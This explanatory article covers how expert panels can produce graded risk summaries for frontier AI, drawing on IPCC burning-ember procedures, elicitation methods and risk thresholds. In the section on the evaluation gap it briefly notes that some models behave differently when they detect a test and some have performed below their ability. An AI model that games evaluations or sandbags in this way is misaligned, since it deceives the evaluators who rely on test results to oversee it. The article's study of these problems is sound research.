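# Making Graded Risk Summaries for Frontier AI from Evidence and Expert Judgement

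## What a graded risk summary is and why frontier AI needs expert judgement

A graded risk summary is a short statement in which a group of assessors grade a risk on an ordered scale and say how confident they are in the grade. An invented example is "AI-assisted attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, within two years: high, medium confidence." The statement first names an outcome and a period. "High" is the assessors' grade for the outcome's severity and probability taken together, on a scale that might run from very low to very high. "Medium confidence" describes the support for that grade, which depends on how much evidence the assessors had, how good it was and how far the experts agreed. It does not mean that the attack has a medium chance of happening, since probability is already part of the grade.

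Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can perform many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions in chemistry. Developers keep releasing new models, so a grade for frontier AI describes the risk as of a particular date. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of serious risks but leave the method largely open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

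### Risk and grade

Standards bodies define risk differently. Koessler and Schuett (2023) quote several definitions in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries. The general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers gains as well as losses. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to the safety standard because they are concerned with harm to people. A grade of "high" is also hard to interpret if it might include possible gains.

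A usable statement of risk needs an outcome, a severity, a probability and a time span. Authors can easily forget the time span, but it matters a good deal. An event with a 5% chance of happening each year, independent of other years, has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of happening at least once in ten years.

*Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper by members of the Society for Risk Analysis, gives several formal descriptions of risk. One is a list of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, cᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and cᵢ its consequence. Another is (C′, Q, K), where C′ is a set of specified consequences, Q is a measure of the uncertainty about them (typically a probability) and K is the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. A graded risk summary is roughly a compressed (C′, Q, K). The grade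 combines C′ and Q into one level, and the confidence statement reports the strength of K.

Assessors who drop Q can badly misread a risk. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, illustrate this with AI hiring tools. Under a common legal threshold, selection is unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the most-selected group. In their example, a tool with an expected ratio of 0.85 looks fair on average, but a wider spread around that average raises the probability of an unfair result by more than 60%. They also reviewed about twenty common fairness metrics and found only one that could express uncertainty as a probability.

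Combining likelihood and severity in one grade can make the grade ambiguous. "High" could mean a probable harm of moderate size or an improbable catastrophe, and readers can tell which only if the scale comes with definitions. A proper grade is one level of the scale with a written boundary on each side. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, uses a severity scale with five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Written descriptions cover physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and intangible harm, such as harm to rights or democracy. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over the levels, so an expert torn between two could put 60 on "substantial" and 40 on "severe". Grading with these descriptions still requires value judgements. The researchers ask, for example, how many deaths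 would equal the systematic suppression of voters.

Most probabilities in such work are subjective, meaning they express how strongly an assessor believes something given what the assessor knows. Aven and colleagues explain a probability of 0.1 by comparing it to the chance of drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining such judgements from experts. Calibration is the match between the probabilities experts state and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten should occur. One can learn almost nothing about calibration from a single event, and for catastrophes without precedent nobody can collect enough events to measure it.

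### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that assessors give to an outcome. Confidence is how well the evidence and the agreement among experts support a judgement. The same likelihood can go with any level of confidence.

Suppose someone has recorded 2,000 tosses of a coin, 1,000 of them heads. They can put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% with high confidence. If they know nothing about whether an unfamiliar AI system will fail at a task it has never been given, they may also put the chance of failure at 50%, but with very low confidence. New evidence changes the less confident estimate more. For someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the probability of failure on the next attempt, after k failures in n attempts, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Eight failures in ten attempts therefore raise the estimate for the AI system from 50% to 9/12,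 or 75%, while by the same formula eight heads in ten more tosses raise the estimate for the coin from 50% to only 1,009/2,012, or 50.1%.

High confidence can also go with a small probability. For example, we can be very confident that two fair dice have a 1 in 36 chance of both landing on six.

Philosophers make a related distinction between the weight of evidence (how much there is) and its balance (how far it favours one hypothesis). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), evidence can be balanced because there is too little of it or because the pieces conflict. A panel might report low confidence in either case, but more research of the same kind would probably help only when there is too little evidence.

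The same entry describes a well-known problem by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is one third, while the probability of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. Some experiments find this pattern less common than its fame suggests, and some theorists think it arises because people suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage. Still, the pattern is some evidence that people care how well founded a probability is, which they cannot learn from a single number.

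Intelligence analysts in the United States use the same distinction. The *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence require them to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement, and forbid them to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence. A paper from the National Intelligence University records confused questions from senior readers who had seen the two together. The invented line about the hospital could cause the same confusion, because "high" includes a likelihood. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) also keeps the two apart in the UN climate panel's assessments.

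### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Since nobody can wait for a catastrophe to check a grade, readers can ask instead whether the grade is reproducible. They may mean three different things by "reproducible".

A panel of nine experts might agree in advance to grade a risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and publish the median, which is the middle grade when all nine are sorted. If their grades are 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the median is 4 and the panel publishes "high".

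An outsider who has the nine answers and the rule can recompute the grade. This checks the arithmetic and the completeness of the record, but not the quality of the answers.

Six months later the organisers show the same nine people the same evidence and ask again. Two who answered 4 now answer 3. The median falls to 3 and the grade to "medium", although recomputing the grade from the original record still gives "high". The organisers have to keep the evidence the same for this test because frontier AI changes within months, and an expert who has seen new results may have a good reason to change their answer.

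Alternatively, another organiser recruits nine different experts, gives them the same written procedure and sees whether they reach "high" without knowing the first panel's answer. This test is the hardest to pass because the result also depends on whom the organisers invited and what those people know. It matters most to a reader who suspects that the grade reflects the choice of panel.

A procedure could pass all three tests and still give the wrong answer. Aven and colleagues call an assessment reliable to the extent that repeating it yields the same results, and valid to the extent that it describes what the assessors set out to describe. Panels that graded every risk "medium" would be perfectly reliable but useless. A more likely failure is that experts share an error. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a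 recent, widely reported failure and so overestimate its likelihood. A second panel that has followed the same news may well overestimate it too. If the evidence includes a faulty test result, every panel that trusts the result will be misled.

Agreement between panels is not an obvious goal either. Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, distinguish analyses based on frequencies from Bayesian ones, which use degrees of belief, and argue that reliability and validity mean different things in each. An estimate of a frequency can be right or wrong about a number in the world, but a degree of belief depends on what the expert knows, so two careful panels with different knowledge may properly differ. A mismatch is then a reason to check the record to see whether the experts knew different things or merely read the question differently.

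### Why counting and testing do not settle the grade

Engineers in older industries can base much of a risk estimate on a model of the machine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from that work, but they stress that such methods assume analysts can identify the possible failures in advance. That assumption does not hold for frontier AI, because it has general-purpose capabilities and operates in open-ended environments.

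Systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-related harms also remain limited for most risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some harms, such as fraud with AI-generated content, are well documented, while others are supported only by laboratory studies and theoretical arguments. Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts said that incident databases suffer from selective reporting and from damage estimates that vary widely between sources. Portals that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record what AI contributed to an attack, even where other sources confirm it. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, researchers will also find it harder to observe attacks without AI for comparison, and may have to measure the difference AI makes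 in experiments with recruited participants.

Many tests of the models exist, but they mostly measure capability. Test results from before release do not reliably predict what a system does in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, and some have performed below their ability in experiments.

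Even an accurate capability test provides only a small part of what is needed to estimate a risk. A benchmark can show that a model can find flaws in software, but the resulting damage depends on who uses the model, how often, against which targets and with what defences in place. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on expert elicitation to get from capability to risk, arguing that the links between them are too complex to calculate directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unsolved how far capability tests can inform decisions about risk.

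Developers hold much of the existing evidence. They know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how it did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or intellectual property. They also have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. Outsiders can seldom rebuild a model to check, since developing a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A panel of outside experts therefore judges from partial information, and the people who are better informed work for the company being assessed.

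Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive proof may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The problem is worse in AI because capabilities improve from month to month, while major laws take years. A graded risk summary gives policymakers an assessment they can use before the evidence is conclusive. A grade of "high, low confidence" means that the danger may be serious and that the next good study could change the grade.

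Aven and colleagues would put less weight on the grade. They argue that when knowledge is weak, probabilities do not adequately convey that weakness, and decision-makers do better to choose measures that work acceptably across many possible values, then monitor and adjust them. This is a sound objection to false precision, but expert judgement is still needed to decide which values are plausible and which warning signs deserve attention.

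Gaps in the evidence also affect expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as slow, costly and open to cognitive biases, and add that experts struggle to give informed answers without some data to start from. In practice, those data come from incident reports and capability tests, and experts are needed because these sources have gaps.

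## How climate scientists made their risk diagrams more reproducible

Since 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, has used coloured diagrams nicknamed "burning embers" to summarise how serious risks become as the world warms. Experts choose where the colours change, and critics complained for years that outsiders could not see how they made these choices. IPCC authors responded by writing down more of their procedure, most thoroughly in two reports in 2019. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues review these changes in *Burning Embers* (2020). Many of them had worked on those reports, so they know the procedures well but are also judging their own work.

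### Reading an ember

An ember is a vertical bar for a single risk, such as damage to coral reefs. Height on the bar represents the rise in global average temperature since pre-industrial times, and the colour at each height shows the level of risk at that temperature. The current colour definitions date from 2014. White means scientists cannot detect an impact and attribute it to climate change. Yellow, for moderate risk, means they can, with at least medium confidence. Red, for high risk, means severe and widespread impacts. Purple, for very high risk, adds irreversible harm and limits to what people and ecosystems can adapt to.

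Neighbouring colours blend over a range of temperatures, which the IPCC calls a transition. Authors now give each transition a lower temperature, an upper temperature and a level of confidence. Hurlbert, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Risk management and decision-making in relation to sustainable development Supplementary Material*, list the values for the IPCC's report on climate change and land. Three of the risks are:

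| Risk | Undetectable to moderate | Moderate to high | High to very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food supply stability | 0.75–0.85°C, high confidence | 0.9–1.4°C, medium confidence | 1.5–2.5°C, medium confidence |
| Permafrost degradation | 0.3–0.7°C, high confidence | 1.1–1.5°C, high confidence | 1.8–2.3°C, medium confidence |
| Soil erosion | 0.8–1.2°C, medium confidence | 2.0–3.5°C, low confidence | 4.0–6.0°C, low confidence |

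At 1.2°C of warming, the risk to food supply stability is a little over halfway from moderate to high. "Medium confidence" applies to the range 0.9–1.4°C, not to the chance of a food crisis.

The blurred part of the bar can mean two things. *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) "burning embers"* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two temperatures as the beginning and end of a change in risk. Zommers and colleagues also treat the width as a sign of uncertainty about where the change happens. A reader who sees a wide blur therefore cannot tell whether the risk grows slowly or the authors were unsure.

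The grade also depends on assumptions about society. Hurlbert and colleagues give two embers for food security. The risk starts to move from moderate to high at 2.5°C of warming in a future with low population growth and effective governance, but at 1.3°C in one with slow economic growth and high inequality. At 2°C, the risk is therefore moderate in the first future and high in the second.

Experts grade the risk in an ember at a given temperature without having to predict when, or whether, the world will reach it, which removes a large uncertainty from their task. Assessors of frontier AI have no measurement as well established as temperature to put on the axis, so they have to choose a date or a level of capability and grade the risk at that point.

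### From author consensus to written criteria

The first embers appeared in the IPCC's 2001 assessment. They were designed to help governments decide what counts as "dangerous" interference with the climate, which the UN climate treaty is meant to prevent. The scientists concluded that no single measure, such as economic loss, could capture everything that mattered, and settled on five "reasons for concern": threats to unique ecosystems and communities, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total harm worldwide, and large one-off events such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

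The scientists read the literature, debated it at their meetings and agreed where each colour should begin. They left out green because it might suggest safety, and defined the other colours only broadly. Yellow meant somewhat negative impacts or low risks, and red meant more negative impacts or higher risks. They did not follow a systematic procedure or document how they chose the boundaries. Even their temperature bands overlapped, with "medium" warming running from 2 to 4°C and "large" warming starting at 3°C.

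Nineteen people revised the assessment for 2007, only two of whom had worked on the 2001 chapter. The team listed seven criteria for deciding which risks to include, among them the size, timing and reversibility of the impacts. It applied six and left the seventh, the importance of the system at risk, to policymakers because that was a value judgement. During drafting, some people objected that both the choice of the five concerns and the risk levels depended too much on expert judgement. Early drafts had a placeholder for a new diagram, but neither the finished chapter nor the summary for policymakers included one. The new diagram appeared in a journal in 2009.

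The scientists defended their judgements by pointing out that these had survived three rounds of IPCC review and been approved in the summaries for policymakers. Review on that scale can catch omissions and weak arguments, but it is poor evidence that another team would have put the boundaries in the same places, because reviewers saw the scientists' answers before forming their own.

In 2016, Michael Oppenheimer and two colleagues also criticised the IPCC's use of expert judgement as "application dependent, controversial and implemented differently across chapters and reports". Other critics wanted the IPCC to combine judgement with numerical models and to publish the full range of experts' answers, including disagreements.

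The 2014 assessment had already partly addressed these complaints. It defined the colours more specifically and added purple to the scale. Experts working on other chapters identified 102 key risks, which the chapter team sorted into eight groups and used to confirm or revise its first judgements. In the assessment and a follow-up paper, the team also attached confidence levels to the transitions. For example, it had high confidence in the point where extreme weather becomes a moderate risk, but only medium confidence in the boundaries for one-off events, because nobody could predict with much certainty when ice sheets would shrink.

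The team still settled the boundaries by group consensus, and the IPCC did not publish the numbers behind its embers until 2018. Researchers who want the earlier numbers have to measure the colours in the printed figures, which adds an error of about 0.1°C, according to Marbaix and colleagues.

### The 2019 land report

The land report borrowed from two established methods for eliciting expert judgement, Delphi and SHELF. A protocol, written before any experts were questioned, set out the research question, the rules for choosing and recruiting experts, the materials, and how answers would be collected and analysed. Eight of the report's authors, from different chapters, regions and disciplines, then served as the experts.

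The work began with a shared database of findings from more than 300 articles. The published tables have columns for the variable a study measured, the climate scenario, the impact at several levels of warming and the potential for adaptation, but none for the quality of the study. Many rows give only the direction of an impact, such as a decrease in yields, with no figure for any level of warming.

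The tables are public, so outsiders can check them. One row records that maize and soybean yields fall by 6% for each day above 30°C. It also lists losses of 6%, 12%, 18%, 24% and 30% per day at successive levels of warming, which does not follow from that finding. The supplement does not show how much weight the experts gave this row or any other, so a reader cannot tell whether the row affected a boundary.

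Once the database was ready, the experts agreed on thresholds for the grades. A risk counted as moderate, for instance, if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people or to affect between 50 and 300 million hectares. They then judged the transitions in three rounds.

In the first round each expert worked alone. For every transition of every ember, they gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the temperature, along with their reasons. The organisers removed the names, combined the answers, plotted their spread and sent the results to the whole group.

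In the second round the experts could revise their answers. They typically went back to the literature on transitions where they had differed from the others. The organisers again compiled the results without names.

The last round was a discussion with a facilitator, whose job was to make sure that dissenting views based on evidence were heard. One expert presented each ember and cited the supporting literature, and the group discussed every transition until it reached consensus.

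On food supply stability, the experts' answers for the lowest and highest transitions moved closer together between the first and second rounds, but their answers for the transition from moderate to high risk hardly changed. The discussion still produced a single range for that transition, 0.9–1.4°C, with medium confidence. The transition from high to very high risk, where the answers had converged, was also given medium confidence. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published ranges and confidence levels that the answers converged for one transition but not the other.

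Some of the later agreement came from clarifying definitions. A "very high" rating requires that the ability to adapt is limited, and the range for the transition to that level narrowed once the experts agreed on what counted as adaptation and as a limit to it. A panel could settle such questions before the first round, which would make the first answers easier to compare.

Zommers and colleagues suggest that the anonymous rounds may have reduced the pressure to follow dominant individuals and the tendency to stick to a first answer. They also say that the measures behind each threshold could have been set out more clearly, and that a more varied panel might have done better. Policymakers could at least learn of the procedure from the caption of the IPCC's *Figure SPM.2*, in the land report's summary for policymakers, which describes the protocol and its three rounds.

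### The 2019 ocean report

In the same year, the IPCC published a report on the ocean and the world's frozen regions. Its chapter on sea level, *Sea Level Rise and Implications for Low-Lying Islands, Coasts and Communities* (Oppenheimer, Glavovic and colleagues, 2019), standardised the scoring and did not use a formal elicitation. Oppenheimer, who co-led the chapter, was one of the critics from 2016. The chapter explains how his team graded four kinds of coast (wealthy cities, crowded atoll islands, large tropical farming deltas and Arctic communities) for sea level rises of 43, 84 and 110 centimetres by 2100.

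Eight chapter authors and outside contributors scored nine metrics. Five raise the risk: the density of people and buildings, damage to natural buffers such as reefs and mangroves, flooding, erosion, and salt entering soil and fresh water. The other four are responses that lower it: sea defences, restored ecosystems, relocation, and measures against sinking land.

The scorers first rated how much each metric contributes to risk today, on a scale from 0 to 6. For each future sea level, they then added as many as 3 points if a metric would raise the risk further, or subtracted as many as 3 if it would lower it. Each score builds on the previous one, so the score at 84 centimetres starts from the score at 43. They did this once for a future in which coastal communities do little more than today and once for the most ambitious response that is technically possible. They then summed the scores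 for the nine metrics without weights and converted the total to a colour on a scale from 0 to 75. The maximum comes from the five metrics that raise risk, each of which can score 6 today and 3 more at each of three sea levels: 5 × (6 + 3 × 3) = 75.

Anyone with the scores can recompute the colour, which isn't possible for a boundary that eight people agreed in conversation. But the fixed formula has drawbacks. It gives a point for erosion the same weight as a point for flooding, and the only stated reason for placing the cut-offs between colours nine or ten points apart is even spacing. Oppenheimer and colleagues acknowledge that salt is not an issue for megacities. A city that scores zero for salt can reach at most 60 points, which is below the last cut-off at 65–66, however bad the flooding gets.

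The scale for coasts also has a fifth risk level, "extremely high", because some places were already at very high risk and a further rise would push them off the usual scale. That makes sense for coasts, but readers can no longer compare the top of this scale directly with the top of the others.

The experts based their scores on published case studies, such as those of New York, Rotterdam and Shanghai for wealthy cities. The supplement names two main authors for that group of cities and gives reasons for the scores. But the experts did not score in independent rounds, so there is no record of how far they disagreed at first or who changed their mind. Zommers and colleagues would have liked several rounds of independent scoring, and they say researchers still need to validate the link between the total score and the actual risk.

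Neither team showed that other experts would reach the same grades. Zommers and colleagues report no case of the same experts repeating the exercise later, or of a second panel doing it with the same evidence.

### Narrow ranges and high confidence

The land panel had to balance the width of a transition range against its confidence in that range. A narrower range is more useful to policymakers but more likely to be wrong.

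Suppose an expert's uncertainty about a boundary follows a bell curve centred on 2.0°C, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The expert would put the chance that the boundary lies within 1.75–2.25°C at 38%, within 1.5–2.5°C at 68% and within 1.0–3.0°C at 95%. A panel can thus report more confidence by widening the range, without knowing any more about the boundary, so readers who compare two embers need to look at both the range and the confidence level.

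According to Zommers and colleagues, the land panel sought a compromise through discussion, keeping each transition as narrow and confidence as high as possible. The IPCC's next full assessment handled this trade-off more explicitly for total harm worldwide, giving two ranges for the same transition, with more confidence in the wider one. Marbaix and colleagues note in their supplement that no IPCC diagram has yet shown such a pair.

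Widening a range does not always raise confidence in it, because there may still be little research behind it. The land panel's range for soil erosion becoming a very high risk runs from 4 to 6°C, and the panel still had low confidence in it.

### New science or new method?

Zommers and colleagues cite a comparison which found that the average midpoint between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 assessment to 1.5°C in the 2007 one. The drop was an important warning if it came from new science, but it could also have come from the changes in the assessment team and its criteria.

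There is good evidence that new scientific findings account for part of the shift. By 2007 researchers knew more about changes in extreme weather and about which regions, especially in Africa, were most at risk. Later changes also have specific scientific explanations. For example, the estimated temperature at which one-off events become a high risk fell from about 5.5°C in 2001 to below 2°C in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, partly because of evidence that ice sheets had shrunk during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Some other boundaries stayed fairly stable across several assessments, which would be surprising if each new team had simply been more pessimistic than the last.

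Differences in method also explain some of the changes. The risk from extreme weather moved to slightly higher temperatures in 2014, probably in part because the new definition of "moderate" required scientists to attribute impacts to climate change. The 2001 assessment also used such broad temperature bands that Zommers and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

Zommers and colleagues conclude that new science and a wider literature explain most of the differences, but they say that a full analysis of the causes was beyond their review. A stronger test would be to give a new panel the old evidence and definitions. If its boundaries matched those of the 2001 team, the change of authors would be an unlikely explanation for the differences. This test would be hard to do properly because nobody recorded exactly what the 2001 team considered or how it weighed it.

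More recent changes are somewhat better documented. Between the 2014 assessment and the next one, several boundaries for the five reasons for concern moved by roughly 1°C, which the IPCC attributes to new evidence about impacts. Scientists had also revised their estimate of past warming, which could have shifted the boundaries without any change in the assessed danger. Marbaix and colleagues cite the IPCC's estimate that this revision accounts for only 0.08°C.

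### What reviewers recommended and what the IPCC did next

Zommers and colleagues recommend that the IPCC adopt a standard protocol combining anonymous judgements with group discussion. The protocol should specify what information the experts receive, how they give their individual answers, how they interact and how they reach consensus. A moderator who is neither a chapter author nor one of the experts should lead the discussion. The IPCC should publish the protocol beforehand and the literature tables and scores afterwards, keep its thresholds the same across reports, and use standard colours and software for the figures. They also suggest combining the two approaches of 2019 by having experts score defined metrics over several independent rounds and then discuss the results.

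They acknowledge practical obstacles, including limited money and meeting time, authors in many time zones and the confidentiality of IPCC drafts. They argue that a more open procedure would make the diagrams more credible, but they did not measure this or ask readers whether they trusted the 2019 diagrams more than earlier ones. They write only that the new procedures "may have" increased transparency and robustness.

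IPCC authors used a multi-round procedure more widely in the assessment cycle that ended in 2023. That cycle produced almost 90% of all embers to date, but some teams published none. The team writing the chapter on Central and South America drew a diagram for a draft, then deleted it and told reviewers that the elicitation had been difficult to carry out. A team writing about mountains assessed key risks but judged the evidence too thin for embers. Gaps in the IPCC's coverage therefore do not mean low risk.

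In 2025 Marbaix and colleagues published a database of the embers from all IPCC reports since 2001, with 178 entries. They also turned the grades into a numerical index: 0 for undetectable, 1 for moderate, 2 for high and 3 for very high, with fractions for the transitions. If the colour changes evenly between temperatures a and b, the index at temperature T is

k + (T − a)/(b − a),

where k is the number of the lower grade. For food supply stability at 2.0°C, this gives 2 + (2.0 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5) = 2.5, halfway between high and very high.

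The index can combine many risks, but it treats the steps between grades as equal. One undetectable risk and one very high risk average 1.5, the same as one moderate and one high risk. Marbaix and colleagues call any choice of spacing partly arbitrary and rely mainly on the median, which depends less on it. They find that the median risk in the regional chapters rises from moderate to high between 1.5 and 2°C. Giving equal weight to each chapter instead of each ember produced very similar results.

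The experts had high or very high confidence in about 40% of the transitions in the database and low confidence in about 15%. Most of the low ratings are for the step to very high risk, where there are fewer studies and the outcome depends more on long-term changes in society. The transitions that matter most to someone worried about catastrophe therefore tend to have the least support.

Collecting the numbers revealed gaps in the record. Marbaix and colleagues excluded one ember, on the ocean's uptake of carbon, from their analysis because the data for one transition appeared inconsistent. More often, the numbers were available but the reasons for them were hard to find. Some chapters explain each transition, but others discuss a risk at length without linking the text to the diagram. Some details may remain only in the experts' own notes.

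The database is not an official IPCC product. The IPCC's data centre publishes a separate file for each figure from the latest cycle, such as the IPCC (2024) data on coastal risks, but Marbaix and colleagues say these files contain little about individual embers beyond the numbers. They advise authors in the next cycle to record the reason for each transition during the elicitation, to change definitions or methods only when necessary, and to document why they made each change.

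That cycle, the IPCC's seventh, was under way by September 2025. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, reports that the IPCC was planning a workshop on assessment methods, focused on whether AI tools could help authors handle the literature. The IPCC's first assessment cited about 60% of indexed climate studies, but its sixth cited only around 15%. Some of that decline may reflect a preference for better studies, but an expert panel's shared database now depends heavily on which studies someone chose to include.

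## Fixing the question, the grades and the evidence in advance

The 2019 land panel settled some disagreements by agreeing on what counted as adaptation, but only after the experts had given their first answers. A panel on frontier AI faces more such ambiguities because the subject has few agreed units. Its organisers can remove many of them by writing down the question, the boundaries between grades and the rules for gathering evidence before any expert answers. Medical reviewers already do much of this. According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (2023), they specify the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes in a protocol and later rate the evidence for each outcome separately. Setting the rules early also stops organisers from moving a boundary after seeing the answers.

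### An answerable question

Two experts who agree on every fact can still disagree about "Is AI cyber risk high?", because one is thinking of phishing emails this month and the other of a national power cut. An answerable version might read:

"How likely is it that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, criminals using AI models publicly available on 1 January 2027 will shut down the clinical computers of at least one EU hospital for 72 hours or longer, if developers keep the safeguards that are in place on that date? How likely would such a shutdown be if criminals had only the AI tools available on 1 January 2023?"

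Specifying 72 hours turns a vague harm into an event that either happens or does not. "Using AI" is harder to establish, since few records include what AI contributed to an attack. Organisers could first ask about all shutdowns of this length, which hospitals can count, and then about the share that depends on AI, which the experts have to estimate.

The date fixes which models the question covers, but those models can improve after release. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Tiers* that one way an older model could become dangerous later is through scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The question should specify whether such improvements count. It should also cover misuse that developers can foresee. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

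Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains with them. If one expert assumes that a model will refuse criminal requests and another assumes that criminals will get round the refusals, they are answering different questions. A panel can ask its experts to estimate both levels. Caputo and colleagues warn that where attackers can remove or circumvent safeguards, as they could in 2025, an extremely capable system may belong in the worst tier whatever protections its developer has added.

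The second half of the example sets a baseline. AI developers often report marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with something else, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that they use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with each new model, these reports can hide a rise in total risk. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 20%, and each of five successive models adds 3 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the chance rises to 35%. A panel avoids this by fixing the baseline to a date and asking for the total risk as well as the difference.

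### Where one grade ends and the next begins

Assessors can define grades by ranges of probability and severity. The UK's National Risk Register has used five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Regulators in older industries also set limits by probability and severity. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

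Frontier AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which tie safety measures to what a model can do. Evaluators can test whether a model has crossed such a threshold, but capability is only a proxy for risk. Two equally capable models can pose different risks if one runs on a monitored service and anyone can download the other.

A third option is expected harm, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Caputo and colleagues propose using it to sort AI systems into risk tiers, each with safety measures chosen beforehand. Their memo draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. For example, they suggest that an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. A single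 cut-off in expected harm can produce all four results only if the serious harm counts as between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one (0.85/0.05 = 17 and 0.95/0.01 = 95). The memo does not set that ratio, so two panels that choose different ratios could grade the same estimates differently.

Expected harm also treats a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths as equal to 100 certain deaths. Some people would accept that, but others think society should take more care to avoid the larger disaster. Some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, are hard to express in numbers. Where estimates are impossible, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions below. They would use capability tiers only where scenarios don't work either.

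They also want safety buffers, so that measurement error does not put a borderline system in too low a tier. If a tier starts at 5% and estimates could be off by 2 percentage points, assessors would put any system estimated above 3% in that tier. This is reasonable for deciding on precautions, but in a graded risk summary it would mix into the grade the uncertainty that the confidence statement is supposed to report separately. The panel should grade its estimate and leave the buffer to whoever decides on precautions.

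Experts like the idea of thresholds more than they agree on how to set them. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report the views of 166 experts questioned in autumn 2024. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone rated every statement. Some of the average ratings were:

| Statement | Average |
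|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a challenge | 1.23 |
| Different harms need different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
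| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts supported both capability and risk thresholds, so the survey results do not favour either. Their support for a scale with many levels was lukewarm, and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked the experts whether thresholds were a good idea, and so may have suggested that they were.

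Probability and severity are a better basis for a graded risk summary than capability, with capability tests used as evidence. Readers want to know how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and a capability grade leaves them to work that out. The organisers also have to choose the number of grades. Krisper (2021) notes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that an odd number gives raters a neutral middle and that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so it can help to add a level beyond the most extreme one the designers expect to need.

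### How a matrix can reverse two risks

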